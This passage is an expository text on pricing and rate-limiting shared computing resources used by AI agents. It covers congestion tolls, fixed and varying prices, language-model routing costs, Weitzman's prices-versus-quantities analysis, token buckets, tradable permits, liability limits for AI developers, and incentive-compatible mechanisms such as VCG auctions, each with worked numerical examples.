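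These local tolls are also easy to calculate. Paccagnan and colleagues show that the best toll for a cost such as 2x + 3x² is twice the toll for x plus three times the toll for x², so a designer can calculate the toll for each term once and reuse it. The best fixed toll can be even simpler. It is 3α when a resource costs each user αx² + βx + γ.

*In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (Paccagnan and Gairing, 2021) proves that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no method can guarantee a lower ratio than the global figures in reasonable computing time, even if the planner could assign every agent directly. The paper's taxes achieve these ratios. To calculate the taxes, the planner first solves an easier problem in which agents can split themselves between routes and the number of users on each resource fluctuates randomly around its planned load. The planned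 loads in the solution determine the tax on each resource.

The limit is much closer to 1 if a single agent adds little to the delay. For costs of the form αx + β, Paccagnan and Gairing give a limit of 1 plus the largest value of α/(α + β) across all resources. If a job takes 1 second on an empty server and each further job adds 0.01 seconds, the limit is 1.01, however many agents there are.

This also explains why marginal-cost tolls can be perfect in one model and harmful in the other. On a fixed set of resources, the tolls approach the ideal as the number of agents grows and each one's influence shrinks, whereas Paccagnan and colleagues obtain the high figures by letting the worst possible network change with the number of agents. A platform with thousands of small, independent agents on a few servers is therefore close to the favourable case, but Paccagnan and Gairing warn that it may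 take a very large number of agents for the tolls to approach the ideal.

A designer who expects a few large agents has to decide which equilibrium to plan for. Marginal-cost tolls guarantee that the best equilibrium is optimal, but they don't protect against the worst one. In *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games*, Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021) report that the taxes that protect best against bad equilibria give no better guarantee for the best equilibrium than for the worst. If the platform can steer agents to a good starting point, for instance by suggesting a server to each, marginal-cost tolls look like the better choice.

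### How firmly agents hold to a bad equilibrium

Bad equilibria may also be easy to disturb. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, measure this with the stability margin. They add up how much each agent's cost would rise if it alone switched to its part of the best plan, then divide by the total cost at the equilibrium. A margin of zero means no agent would lose anything by switching.

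In the three-server game, A would lose 0.5 minutes by moving alone to the shared server, and B would lose 0.2 minutes by moving alone to the reserve. These losses add up to 0.7 minutes and the total delay is 3.5 minutes, so the margin is 0.7/3.5, or 0.2. The bad equilibrium takes about 1.6 times as long as the best plan.

The ratio is worst when the slow server takes 3 minutes and the reserve takes 1. The bad equilibrium then takes 4 minutes in total, while the best plan takes 2. At these times, A would bear 3 minutes on either of its servers and B 1 minute on either of its own, so neither gains by switching. If the slow server were any slower, or the reserve any faster, the bad equilibrium would disappear.

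Hill and colleagues prove that in every game that reaches the worst-case bound, with or without local tolls, each agent is indifferent between its current action and its action under the best plan. A small rebate, or a few agents trying alternatives at random, might therefore be enough to dislodge the worst equilibria. But indifferent agents may also stay where they are, since they gain nothing by moving alone. The result doesn't extend to equilibria that are poor but not the worst possible. With the original numbers, a rebate would have to be worth more than 0.2 minutes to move B, or more than 0.5 minutes to move A.

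### Agents that value time differently

If operators value time differently, the platform has to decide whether to minimise the minutes of delay or their cost in money. The marginal external cost in money is l′(x) multiplied by the sum of what a minute is worth to each agent using the resource, so it depends on which agents are using the resource as well as how many.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 agents run urgent jobs, for which each minute of delay costs 10 cents, and the other 800 run background jobs, for which it costs 1 cent. The agents still choose between the steady server and the fast one.

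| Toll on the fast server | Agents on the fast server | Total delay (agent-minutes) | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All 1,000 | 1,000 | $28.00 |
| 0.5 cents | 200 urgent, 300 background | 750 | $16.50 |
| 2 cents | 200 urgent | 840 | $12.00 |

The 0.5-cent toll minimises the total minutes of delay, but the 2-cent toll minimises their total monetary cost. The 2-cent toll is the Pigouvian charge because one more agent would delay 200 urgent jobs by a thousandth of a minute each, at a combined cost of 2 cents.

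If a platform used the average value of time, its toll would not produce the load it was calculated for. The average is 2.8 cents a minute, so the usual calculation for a load of 500 gives a toll of 1.4 cents. No background agent would pay that to save a minute worth 1 cent, so the load would fall to 200 instead of 500.

Tolls can achieve the first aim, minimising total delay, even when users trade off time and money differently. Richard Cole, Yevgeniy Dodis and Tim Roughgarden proved this in 2003 for users who all travel between the same two points. Lisa Fleischer, Kamal Jain and Mohammad Mahdian extended the result in 2004 to users with different starting points and destinations, and showed how to find the tolls with a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Both results assume that each user adds very little to the traffic and that the planner knows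 how users' values of time are distributed.

A platform may not be able to see which agents are on which server. Fujishima's *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (2025) proposes a toll for a planner who knows how many users there are of each type but observes only the total on each route. The planner works out the best assignment of users to routes in advance, then sets each toll as if the mix of types on that route already matched the assignment. The tolls are usually wrong at first, but they become correct if users reach that assignment.

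In one example, the same 200 urgent and 800 background agents share two identical servers, each of which takes x/1000 minutes when x agents use it. The best plan is to give one server to the urgent agents and the other to the background agents. Urgent jobs then wait 0.2 minutes, background jobs wait 0.8 minutes, and the delay costs $10.40.

Suppose half of each type start on each server. The delay costs $14.00, and the true external cost is 1.4 cents on both servers. If the platform charges that amount, the servers have the same delay and the same toll, so no agent has a reason to move. Under Fujishima's rule, the platform would treat everyone on the first server as urgent and everyone on the second as background. It would charge 5 cents on the first and 0.5 cents on the second, which breaks the tie. Under the best plan, the tolls would be 2 cents and 0.8 cents, and no agent of either type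 would gain by switching.

Fujishima proves that this rule leads users to the best plan from any starting mix if they learn by replicator dynamics, a model in which options that do better than average gain users. The proof covers two types of user on a simple network with delays that rise linearly. Fujishima also shows that charging the true external cost at each moment can fail in a case where the cruder rule succeeds. When users differ, the total benefit has more than one peak, so a population that improves step by step can stop at a lower one.

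### What a fixed toll loses

The toll x·l′(x) changes with the load, but a platform may prefer to post a fixed toll. In the original two-server example, a fixed toll of 0.5 minutes works as well as a varying one. The best load on the fast server is 500 whenever at least 500 agents turn up, so the toll is right at all those times, and it drives nobody away when fewer turn up. A fixed toll works here because the other server, where displaced agents go, never slows down.

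Jalota and colleagues studied fixed tolls in two models of commuter traffic. In the first, drivers want to cross a bottleneck at different times. They can queue, travel earlier or later than they would like, or take public transport. In the second, the capacity of a whole city's roads depends on how crowded they are. In both models, Jalota and colleagues compared the fixed toll that raises the most revenue with the best toll that varies over time.

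In the bottleneck model, the fixed toll always raises at least half as much revenue as the varying one, and at least two-thirds as much in many realistic cases. Total cost to travellers, which includes queueing and arriving early or late, is at most twice the minimum unless public transport is much less attractive than driving, in which case there is no such limit. In the city model, the fixed toll also raises at least two-thirds as much revenue and keeps total cost within twice the minimum, but only over a range of realistic conditions.

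Jalota and colleagues found smaller losses in models fitted to the bridge between San Francisco and Oakland and to New York's congestion zone. In these models, fixed tolls raised roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the maximum revenue, and total cost was at most 8 to 25 per cent above the minimum. For conditions matching the tolls that the two cities actually charge, the loss was under 1 per cent of total cost. They did not observe the effects of a varying toll in either place.

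A few price levels can recover part of the difference. Jalota and colleagues describe a result by Laih (1994) for commuters who all want to arrive at the same time and have no alternative to driving. A toll with m levels removes m/(m + 1) of the queueing that a continuously varying toll would remove, so three levels remove three-quarters. The result does not directly apply to commuters with different preferred arrival times.

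One argument for fixed tolls is that drivers find it hard to follow a price that changes every few minutes. This argument is weaker for software agents, which can look up the price before each request. The platform still has to measure its load and calculate the price, and varying the price may not be worth that effort if agents have a good alternative. The case for a varying price is strongest when agents have no good alternative and the resource often runs close to capacity.

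### Congestion prices for choosing a language model

*Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (Guo, Jasin and Lin, 2026) applies marginal-cost pricing to an organisation that runs several language models on its own servers. Each job is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a prompt is unsafe. Software called a router assigns jobs to models. It can answer at once, or query one model and then decide whether to query another. It is designed to minimise the combined cost of wrong answers, query fees and delay.

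In their model, a server that completes μ queries a second on average and receives Λ has an average delay of 1/(μ − Λ) seconds, including the time to process the query. If each second of delay costs h, the price of sending one more query there is

h/(μ − Λ) + hΛ/(μ − Λ)².

The first term is the cost of the query's own delay. The second is the delay it adds to other queries, and it is the toll x·l′(x) in another notation. Near capacity, the second term grows much faster than the first. For a server that completes 10 queries a second, with delay costing 1 cent a second, the figures are:

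| Queries arriving per second | Cost of the query's own delay (cents) | Cost to other queries (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 9.5 | 2.0 | 38.0 |

Suppose a second opinion from this model reduces the expected cost of errors by 3 cents and has a fee of 0.4 cents. It is worth requesting if the price of congestion is below 2.6 cents. With plenty of such jobs, a router that used the full price of congestion would send about 8 queries a second, and each would take half a second. Separate operators who paid no toll would keep sending queries until the load reached about 9.6 a second. Each query would then take 2.6 seconds, and the delay would cancel out the net benefit of the second opinion.

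To find the best policy, Guo and colleagues add each model's congestion price to its fee. The router can then choose the cheapest plan for each type of job separately, where a plan specifies which model to query first and what to do after each possible answer. These choices determine the loads, which in turn determine the prices, so the calculation has to find prices consistent with the loads they produce. Total cost is convex here too, and Guo and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal exactly when it uses only the cheapest plans at the prices it generates. Several policies may be optimal, but they all put the same load on each model.

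In numerical experiments with two types of job and models that specialised in one or the other, this method cost 5.8 per cent less on average, and at most 24.4 per cent less, than a policy that counted processing time but ignored queueing. In other settings, simpler policies did nearly as well. The experiments used simulated costs and accuracies, and the theory assumes that, given the true answer, the models make mistakes independently. Language models trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes, which would make second opinions less valuable than the method assumes.

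The prices depend on average loads, so they do not respond to a sudden queue. They also require the organisation to control most of the traffic on its servers, and Guo and colleagues exclude shared external services where other customers cause much of the delay. The organisation in their model bears all the delay, so its router has to count both terms of the price. A platform that serves separate operators should charge them only the second term.

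## Choosing between a charge and a rate limit

A platform has to set its charge before it knows exactly how much agents will want to use the platform. If demand turns out as expected, a charge and a rate limit can have the same effect. For example, a charge of 40 cents per thousand requests may lead agents to send 10,000 requests a minute, the same load as under a limit of 10,000. If demand is higher than expected, the load rises under the charge but stays at 10,000 under the limit, however much agents would pay to send more.

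In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which of these mistakes does more harm. He rejected the common argument that setting a price takes less information than setting a quantity. He argued that both require the same knowledge of costs and benefits, and that their results differ only when that knowledge is wrong.

### Which mistake costs more

Weitzman's argument about the production of goods also applies to a shared service. Suppose that as load increases, the agents' marginal benefit falls with slope b and the marginal harm to others rises with slope d. The platform finds the load at which it expects the two to be equal, then either caps use at that load or charges their common value, p, for each unit of use. Afterwards, the agents' marginal benefit unexpectedly rises by u.

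Let x be the amount by which the load exceeds the plan. The marginal benefit is now p + u − bx, and the marginal harm is p + dx. The best load is where they are equal, at x = u/(b + d). A cap keeps x at 0. With a charge, agents use more until their marginal benefit falls back to p, at x = u/b.

For each unit by which the load misses the best level, the gap between marginal benefit and marginal harm widens by b + d. The loss is therefore a triangle with an area of half of (b + d) times the square of the miss. The cap misses by u/(b + d), so it loses

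u²/(2(b + d)).

The charge misses by u/b − u/(b + d), which is ud/(b(b + d)), so it loses

u²d²/(2b²(b + d)).

The charge's loss is the cap's loss multiplied by (d/b)², so the charge is better when d is less than b and worse when d is greater. An equal fall in demand produces the same losses as long as agents still use the whole cap, which they will if access is free and one more request is still worth something to them.

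In the table below, the marginal benefit of a thousand requests is 50 cents minus 1 cent for every thousand already sent that minute, so b is 1. At 10,000 requests a minute, the marginal benefit and the marginal harm are both 40 cents, so the platform either charges 40 cents per thousand requests or caps the load at 10,000 a minute. Demand then rises, which adds 5 cents to the marginal benefit at every load.

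| | Best load | Load with charge | Loss with charge (cents a minute) | Load with cap | Loss with cap (cents a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rises steeply (d = 4) | 11,000 | 15,000 | 40 | 10,000 | 2.5 |
| Harm barely rises (d = 0.25) | 14,000 | 15,000 | 0.625 | 10,000 | 10 |

The loss from the charge is 16 times the loss from the cap in the first case, and one-sixteenth of it in the second. A server close to capacity resembles the first case. Storage resembles the second case, since the thousandth record takes up about as much space as the first record.

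Uncertainty about how much harm a request does favours neither the charge nor the rate limit, because the error is equally damaging under both, unless harm and demand rise together. In that case, it favours the rate limit. This could happen if a news event sends both agents and people to the same service. In the second row of the table, the charge would lose its whole advantage if marginal harm rose by about 1.9 cents whenever demand rose by 5.

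Uncertainty about how agents respond to prices also favours the cap. If their response is equally likely to be half or one and a half times what the platform expects, Weitzman's formula favours the charge only when d is less than 0.8b. A charge is riskiest when b is close to zero, as it may be when thousands of copies of one agent do similar work. If a request is worth 2 cents to every copy, raising the charge from 1.9 to 2.1 cents cuts requests from their full number to zero.

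Watson and Ridker (1984), in *Losses from effluent taxes and quotas under uncertainty*, point out that these comparisons assume that the marginal curves are straight lines and that errors move the cost curve up or down without changing its slope. The rule is therefore most reliable for small surprises. It also assumes that the platform cannot change its choice for a while. Weitzman notes that the comparison would not matter if the planner could adjust continually and everyone responded at once. It still matters for a platform that can change its prices every second, because agents can flood a server in less time.

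### Harms with a threshold

Some services work normally up to a certain load and then fail for everyone. In Weitzman's terms, the marginal harm curve is almost vertical at that point, which strongly favours a cap. His example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price for flights would attract the cheapest planes, but too few might come, so it is better to order the number needed.

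Suppose the service in the example above does no harm below 12,000 requests a minute and crashes above that. A charge of 40 cents produces an average load of 10,000, but when demand is 5 cents higher, the load reaches 15,000 and the service crashes. A charge of 43 cents would keep the load at 12,000 in those minutes, but agents would send only 7,000 requests in an ordinary minute and 2,000 when demand was 5 cents lower than usual. Much of the capacity would go unused, and a 6-cent rise in demand would still crash the service.

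Capping total requests at 12,000 prevents the crash however high demand goes. To set the cap, the platform needs to know the threshold, but not what a request is worth to anyone.

### Token buckets and limits on the total

A common way to enforce a rate limit is a token bucket, a counter of the requests an agent can still make. Its tokens are unrelated to the word fragments that language models read. Suppose each agent's bucket holds up to 100 tokens and gains 10 a second. Each request uses one token, and the platform refuses any request that arrives when the bucket is empty.

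An agent that has been idle can send 100 requests at once. Three seconds later it has 30 tokens, so if it sends another 50 requests, the platform accepts 30 and refuses 20. In any period of t seconds, the agent can make at most 100 + 10t requests, or 700 in a minute. The refill rate sets the long-run average, and the size of the bucket sets the largest burst. A platform can also deduct more tokens for heavier work, such as 20 for a search of the whole database.

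A per-agent rate limit does not cap the population's total requests. At 10 requests a second each, a hundred agents can send 1,000 requests a second and a thousand can send 10,000, and an operator can start another thousand agents in seconds. If a thousand agents start with full buckets of 100 requests each, they can send 100,000 requests at once without any agent exceeding its limit.

Regulators of factories face the same problem, although new factories take longer to build than new agents. Spulber (1985), in *Effluent Regulation and Long-Run Optimality*, showed that a uniform pollution standard for each firm leads to too many firms and too much total pollution, because a firm that meets the standard pays nothing for the pollution it still causes. Taxes and tradable permits remain efficient when small firms can enter and leave freely. *AI Cap-and-Trade* points out that total emissions can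 also keep growing under schemes that award each company credits for staying below a baseline, because new companies earn credits too.

To limit the total, the platform needs a bucket that all agents share. If it holds 2,000 tokens and gains 1,000 a second, the whole population can send at most 2,000 + 1,000t requests in t seconds, however many agents there are. On its own, a shared bucket lets the fastest senders take most of the tokens, so a platform would normally require each request to pass both an individual limit and the shared one. It could instead divide the shared refill equally among active operators. With 100 operators each would get 10 tokens a second, and with 1,000 each would get one. (Equal division gives an operator a reason to pose as several, a problem for a later section.)

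### What a cap wastes, and how resale helps

A cap keeps the load down but does not ensure that the agents that need access most get it. Suppose 1,000 agents each want one of 500 places on a server. A place is worth 10 cents to each of 200 urgent agents and 1 cent to each of the other 800. If places go to whoever arrives first, and urgency doesn't affect when agents arrive, about 100 urgent agents and 400 of the others get in. The places are then worth $14 in total. Giving places to all 200 urgent agents and 300 of the others would raise the total to $23.

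This waste counts against caps in Weitzman's comparison. He considers a planner who gives each firm a fixed quota, and shows that a single price does better relative to these quotas as the number of independent firms grows. If operators' demands shift independently, a charge beats separate quotas whenever d is less than b times the number of operators. In the steep case above, where b = 1 and d = 4 favoured the cap, the charge does better once there are at least five operators.

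Independence is a strong assumption for AI agents. With many operators and the same slopes, the charge does better than the rate limit only if the correlation between operators' demands is below b/d, or 0.25. Weitzman expected the correlation to be close to 1 for similar firms that use similar technology. Agents built on the same few language models may well fit that description, particularly if the same events prompt them to act.

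Resale removes the waste without raising the cap. If the platform gives 500 permits to agents at random and lets them trade, the 100 urgent agents without permits can buy them from background agents at any price between 1 and 10 cents. Each sale creates 9 cents of value, so the total rises from $14 to $23. Because trading moves the permits to their most valuable uses, the choice between a charge and a cap again depends on the slopes for the population as a whole.

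*AI Cap-and-Trade* analyzes how a tradable quota affects a company's use of computing power. If an operation costs the company *a* and a permit for one sells for *b* (a price here, not a slope), the company behaves as if each operation cost *a* + *b*, whether it buys permits or sells them, because using a permit means giving up the chance to sell it. Its free allocation affects its wealth but not how much computing power it uses.

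That result assumes a fixed allocation, but *AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes giving companies free allowances in proportion to how much computing they do. If a platform allocated request quotas this way, agents would have a reason to send useless requests now to earn a larger quota later. A fixed allocation or an auction would avoid this.

Trading can also undermine a cap if one permit covers several resources. If two databases each fail at 6,000 requests a minute, 12,000 interchangeable permits would let agents send every request to the same one. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed quotas can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes.

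A token bucket is a limited form of banking, since an idle agent can save tokens for a later burst. *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018) uses a two-period model of pollution permits to show that one of two policies, a fixed price or a fixed quantity, always does better than letting firms move permits between periods. A fixed quantity is better when harm rises steeply with pollution, because it stops firms from concentrating their pollution in one period. When harm rises slowly, a fixed price is better because it gives firms more useful flexibility than banking does. The model doesn't describe servers, and it assumes that firms know their costs for both periods in advance, but it suggests keeping buckets small on a service that can fail within seconds.

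### The toll as the price of capacity

Under a cap with resale, the price of a permit shows what the last unit of capacity is worth. Economists call this the shadow price of the limit, meaning the gain from relaxing it by one unit. For the service that crashes above 12,000 requests a minute, the shadow price per thousand requests is 38 cents in an ordinary minute, 43 cents in a busy one and 33 cents in a quiet one. A toll equal to the shadow price would produce a load of exactly 12,000 requests in each case.

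A platform that knew demand at every moment could therefore use the toll instead of the cap. In practice it's easier to fix the cap and let trading reveal the price. The platform can also use that price to decide whether to add capacity. If capacity for another thousand requests a minute costs 25 cents a minute to rent, it is worth renting even in quiet minutes.

When agents also delay one another below the limit, the right toll is the sum of the congestion charge and the shadow price. In the first section's example, a fast server corrupted records when more than 600 agents used it, and the steady server took 2 minutes. Holding the load at 600 required a toll of 1.4 minutes. Of this, 0.6 minutes is the delay that one more agent would impose on the others. The remaining 0.8 minutes is the shadow price of the safety limit, which is the total delay that raising the limit by one agent would save.

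### Combining a cap with a price

Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed combining tradable permits with a price ceiling and floor. The regulator issues a fixed number of permits, but sells more if their price reaches the ceiling and buys some back if it falls to the floor. *A Safety Valve for Emissions Trading* (2009) describes the ceiling as a safety valve, a tax polluters can pay to exceed their permits.

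The table again uses the case where harm rises steeply, with b = 1 and d = 4. The platform issues quota for 10,000 requests a minute and allows resale. In the third and fourth rows, the platform also sells extra quota at 44 cents per thousand requests.

| Policy | Load if demand rises by 5 cents | Loss (cents a minute) | Load if demand rises by 10 cents | Loss (cents a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
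| Charge of 40 cents | 15,000 | 40 | 20,000 | 160 |
| Cap of 10,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Cap plus extra quota at 44 cents | 11,000 | 0 | 16,000 | 40 |
| The same, with at most 2,000 extra | 11,000 | 0 | 12,000 | 0 |

The floor works in the same way when demand falls. If demand is 5 cents lower than expected and the platform buys back quota at 36 cents, the load falls to 9,000, which is the best level. The losses are zero because the numbers were chosen to suit these two surprises. But on average, a well-chosen combination can't do worse than a charge or a cap alone, because each is a special case of it.

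The third row also shows that when demand rises by 10 cents, a safety valve that sells unlimited extra quota at 44 cents does worse than the plain cap. Weber and Neuhoff (2010) argue more generally that tight controls on the permit price tend to make total emissions more variable, which raises expected damage if damage grows faster than emissions. If a service has a known breaking point, the platform should stop selling extra quota before the load reaches that point.

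More price steps allow a closer match to the harm. *Quantities with Prices* (Burtraw, Holt and colleagues, 2020) finds that when compliance costs are uncertain, a permit supply that grows with the permit price is more efficient than a pure cap or a pure tax. Charges can also follow a rising schedule. *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington, 2010) finds that the best schedule is steeper when costs are more uncertain across the whole population and flatter when firms differ more in ways the regulator can see. A steep schedule restrains the total, but firms then face different prices for their last unit, so the reductions do not come from the firms that can make them most cheaply.

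### Harms too large for the operator to pay

Charging for damage after it happens works only if the operator can pay. Someone who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to avoid causing it. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment-proof problem" in 1986.

Suppose an operator owns $50,000, and an action that would earn it $100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 million of damage. The expected damage is $1,000, so the operator should not take the action. But it can lose at most $50,000, so its expected payment is only $5. It will go ahead, and so would any operator with less than $1 million.

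*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for AI developers, using an earlier version of a model by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles. If a developer's tax can't exceed its revenue, the developer may release a moderately risky algorithm without testing, because even the worst outcomes cost it no more than that revenue. In this model, charging for expected damage in advance avoids the problem if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. An advance charge of $1,000 would also deter the operator with $50,000. The platform could instead require a deposit or insurance, although few operators could deposit $10 million.

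To set an advance charge, the platform has to estimate the probability of harm, and it may have no data to base that estimate on. For a $10 million harm, the right charge is $1,000 if the chance is 1 in 10,000, but $10,000 if it is 1 in 1,000. Setting a cap also requires an estimate, but a cap that is too high still limits the total amount of the activity.

### When the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk

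In a later model, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) assumes that the developer is more optimistic than the rest of society. Nobody knows at first how much harm the algorithm will do. The developer can test it on a small group in the first period, and a larger test is more likely to reveal the harm. In the second period, the developer can release the algorithm to everyone or withdraw it.

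A tax on actual damage fails because an optimistic developer expects little damage and therefore a small tax. If the regulator expects $1,000 of damage and the developer expects $100, a release that earns $500 looks profitable to the developer, even though it will have to pay for all the damage that occurs. A tax on the regulator's estimate, collected in advance, needs two corrections. The first accounts for the developer's lower estimate of the harm it will suffer itself, and is small when the developer is one of millions of people affected. The second accounts for the developer's optimism about test results, which leads it to test on too many people because it expects good results and a profitable release.

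The regulator cannot observe this optimism, and a developer, if asked, would exaggerate its pessimism to pay less tax. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that taxes proportional to the number of users therefore fail to produce the best outcome, but only at the test stage. In the second period, the regulator can set the tax to zero if the algorithm is worth releasing, or take all the revenue if it is not.

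The error can be large. Suppose the chance that a test reveals the harm grows with the square root of the number of testers. The best number of testers then grows with the square of the ratio of the expected benefit of learning to the cost of adding a tester, until the test is large enough to be sure of revealing the harm. A developer whose optimism triples that ratio will want a test nine times as large as is best for society.

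Under their alternative, the regulator caps the size of the test, then approves or withdraws the algorithm once the results are in. In the model this achieves the best outcome, even if developers cannot pay for all the damage they cause. Every developer wants a test at least as large as the cap allows, so they all choose the same size and the regulator does not need to know what they believe. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority set up a similar scheme in 2015, a "regulatory sandbox" in which firms try new products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since followed. A platform could admit a new type of agent on a few hundred accounts before deciding whether to open it to everyone.

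The case against charges has limits. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax that jumps sharply, taking the developer's revenue if it departs from the approved test size, would achieve the same result as the cap. They also judge outcomes by society's beliefs, so they count the developer's optimism as an error. If the developer is optimistic because it knows its own system better, a cap prevents it from acting on that knowledge. In their 2023 model, where the developer also chooses how far to depart from existing technology, testing and approval do not guarantee the best outcome, because the developer may still build something too risky.

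### Keeping a charge inside the limit

Even where a charge suits the harm, a limit protects against agents that do not respond to the charge. An agent stuck in a loop might send 1,000 requests a second. At 40 cents per thousand, it would owe $1,440 after an hour, but it would have sent 3.6 million requests before its operator saw the bill. The token bucket described above would have let through only 36,100 in that hour.

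A rate limit alone gives agents no reason to use less than it allows, and they may learn to stay just below it. If requests below the limit still delay others, a charge for that delay discourages requests that are worth less than the delay they cause. A platform that has to protect a fragile service can put a hard cap on total use and charge for use within it. The charge is the main restraint on use when demand is low. If demand surges, the cap limits the load, and the platform can raise the charge or allow resale to decide which requests get through.

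## Getting honest reports from a large population

When 200 urgent agents and 800 background agents shared two servers, the right toll on the fast one was 2 cents. The platform could calculate this only because it knew that a minute of delay cost each urgent agent 10 cents and each background agent 1 cent. In practice, it may have to ask for these figures from operators, who may have a reason to lie.

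Suppose the platform asks every agent what a minute is worth to it, then charges each agent on the fast server a toll equal to a thousandth of the total reported by the agents on that server. If everyone is honest, the 200 urgent agents report 10 cents each, or 2,000 cents in total, and each pays 2 cents. If one of them reports only 1 cent, the toll falls by 0.009 cents. That agent still uses the fast server, so it gains slightly by lying.

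If the platform gives free priority to the agents that report the greatest urgency, background agents have the opposite incentive, to claim that they are urgent.

A mechanism is a rule that turns agents' reports into an allocation and a set of payments. It is incentive compatible if no agent gains by misreporting. A platform needs reports if it has to reserve capacity in advance, or if the right charge depends on which agents are using the resource as well as how many. Otherwise, it can often adjust a price until the load is right, or let agents trade permits.

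### Paying for the loss to others

William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the standard solution in separate papers between 1961 and 1973. Under a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, the platform chooses the allocation with the greatest total reported value. It then charges each agent the loss its presence causes the others, which is the total value they could have had without it minus the total value they get with it.

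Suppose a server has two free slots and three agents each want one. A slot is worth 10 cents to A, 7 cents to B and 4 cents to C, so A and B get the slots.

| Agent | Value to the others if this agent were absent | Value to the others now | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 (B and C) | 7 (B) | 4 |
| B | 14 (A and C) | 10 (A) | 4 |
| C | 17 (A and B) | 17 (A and B) | 0 |

A and B each pay 4 cents because each keeps out C, who would have gained 4 cents from a slot.

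No agent can do better by lying. If C claimed a value of 8 cents, it would take B's slot and pay 7 cents for something worth 4. If A claimed 5 cents, nothing would change, and if it claimed 3, it would lose a slot on which it gains 6 cents. More generally, an agent's net gain is the total value to all agents, including itself, minus what the others could have had without it. Its report cannot affect the amount subtracted, and the platform maximises the total if the agent tells the truth. Lying therefore cannot help it, whatever the other agents report.

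The payment is a Pigouvian charge for a whole allocation. The platform calculates it the same way it would bill a fleet for all the delay it adds to other operators' agents, except that it uses reported values.

One drawback is that the platform has to compute the best allocation with everyone present, then again with each winner removed in turn. For identical slots, it only has to sort the bids. But if jobs need different combinations of processors, memory and time, even 30 jobs give more than a billion possible sets to accept, and no known method solves every problem of this kind quickly. If the platform settles for a good allocation instead of the best one, it can lose the guarantee of honesty, because the argument above assumed that the platform maximises total value.

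The payments can also leave the platform with a surplus or a deficit. In the example it collects 8 cents. If it refunded this in equal shares, C could raise its own refund from 2.7 cents to 4.6 by claiming a value of 6.9 cents, which would bring the total collected to 13.8. When agents sell as well as buy, the platform may have to add money. Suppose a permit is worth 2 cents to the operator that holds it and 10 cents to another operator. The buyer pays the 2 cents of value that the seller gives up, the seller receives the 10 cents of value that the buyer gets, and the platform has to supply the other 8 cents.

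Collusion is a further weakness. Suppose agent D needs both slots and values the pair at 12 cents, while E and F want one slot each and value it at 3 cents. Honest reports give both slots to D. But if E and F each claim a value of 13 cents, they win the slots and pay nothing. Without E, F would still win a slot, because its reported 13 cents exceeds D's 12, so E appears to cause no loss to the others. The same is true of F. The slots then produce a total value of 6 cents instead of the 12 that D would have gained.

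### When lying stops paying

A designer who accepts approximate honesty has more mechanisms to choose from. According to *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015), John Roberts and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1976 that large markets whose prices balance supply and demand are approximately strategy-proof, meaning that a trader gains little by misstating its demand. A trader can push a price down by hiding some of its demand, but in a large market one trader barely moves the price. The result requires prices that respond smoothly to demand, because one report may still matter if prices can jump.

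Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, turned this idea into a criterion for mechanisms of many kinds. Consider an agent with true preferences t that is thinking of reporting t′ instead. Suppose the reports of the other n − 1 agents are independent draws from the same probability distribution, and that the distribution has full support, meaning that every possible report has some chance of appearing. The mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if, for every such distribution and every ε > 0, there is a population size above which

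expected value of reporting t ≥ expected value of reporting t′ − ε

for all t and t′. The other reports need not be honest. The criterion is weaker than exact strategy-proofness in two ways. It allows a small gain from lying, and it averages over what the others might report instead of covering every case.

A uniform-price auction, in which every winner pays the same price, meets the criterion. If the price is the highest losing bid and each agent wants one slot, winners pay exactly the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, and honesty is the best policy in a population of any size. Ausubel et al. (2014) note that honesty may not be the best policy for bidders who want several units. Suppose one operator values the first of two slots at 10 cents and the second at 6, while a rival values a single slot at 5. If the operator bids honestly, it wins both slots at 5 cents each and gains 6 cents. If it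 hides its demand for the second slot, it wins one slot for nothing and gains 10.

This trick achieves almost nothing in a large auction. If 1,000 bids are spread evenly between 0 and 10 cents, withdrawing one lowers the price by only about 0.01 cents. The operator saves that amount on the slot it keeps but gives up any profit on the other slot. With 100,000 bids and a hundred times as many slots, the saving is about 0.0001 cents.

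A pay-as-bid auction, in which each winner pays its own bid, fails the criterion. Suppose the lowest winning bid is about 5 cents. An agent that values a slot at 10 cents gains nothing by bidding honestly, but it gains 4.9 cents by bidding 5.1. A larger population doesn't reduce this gain, and it makes the lowest winning bid easier to predict, so underbidding becomes less risky.

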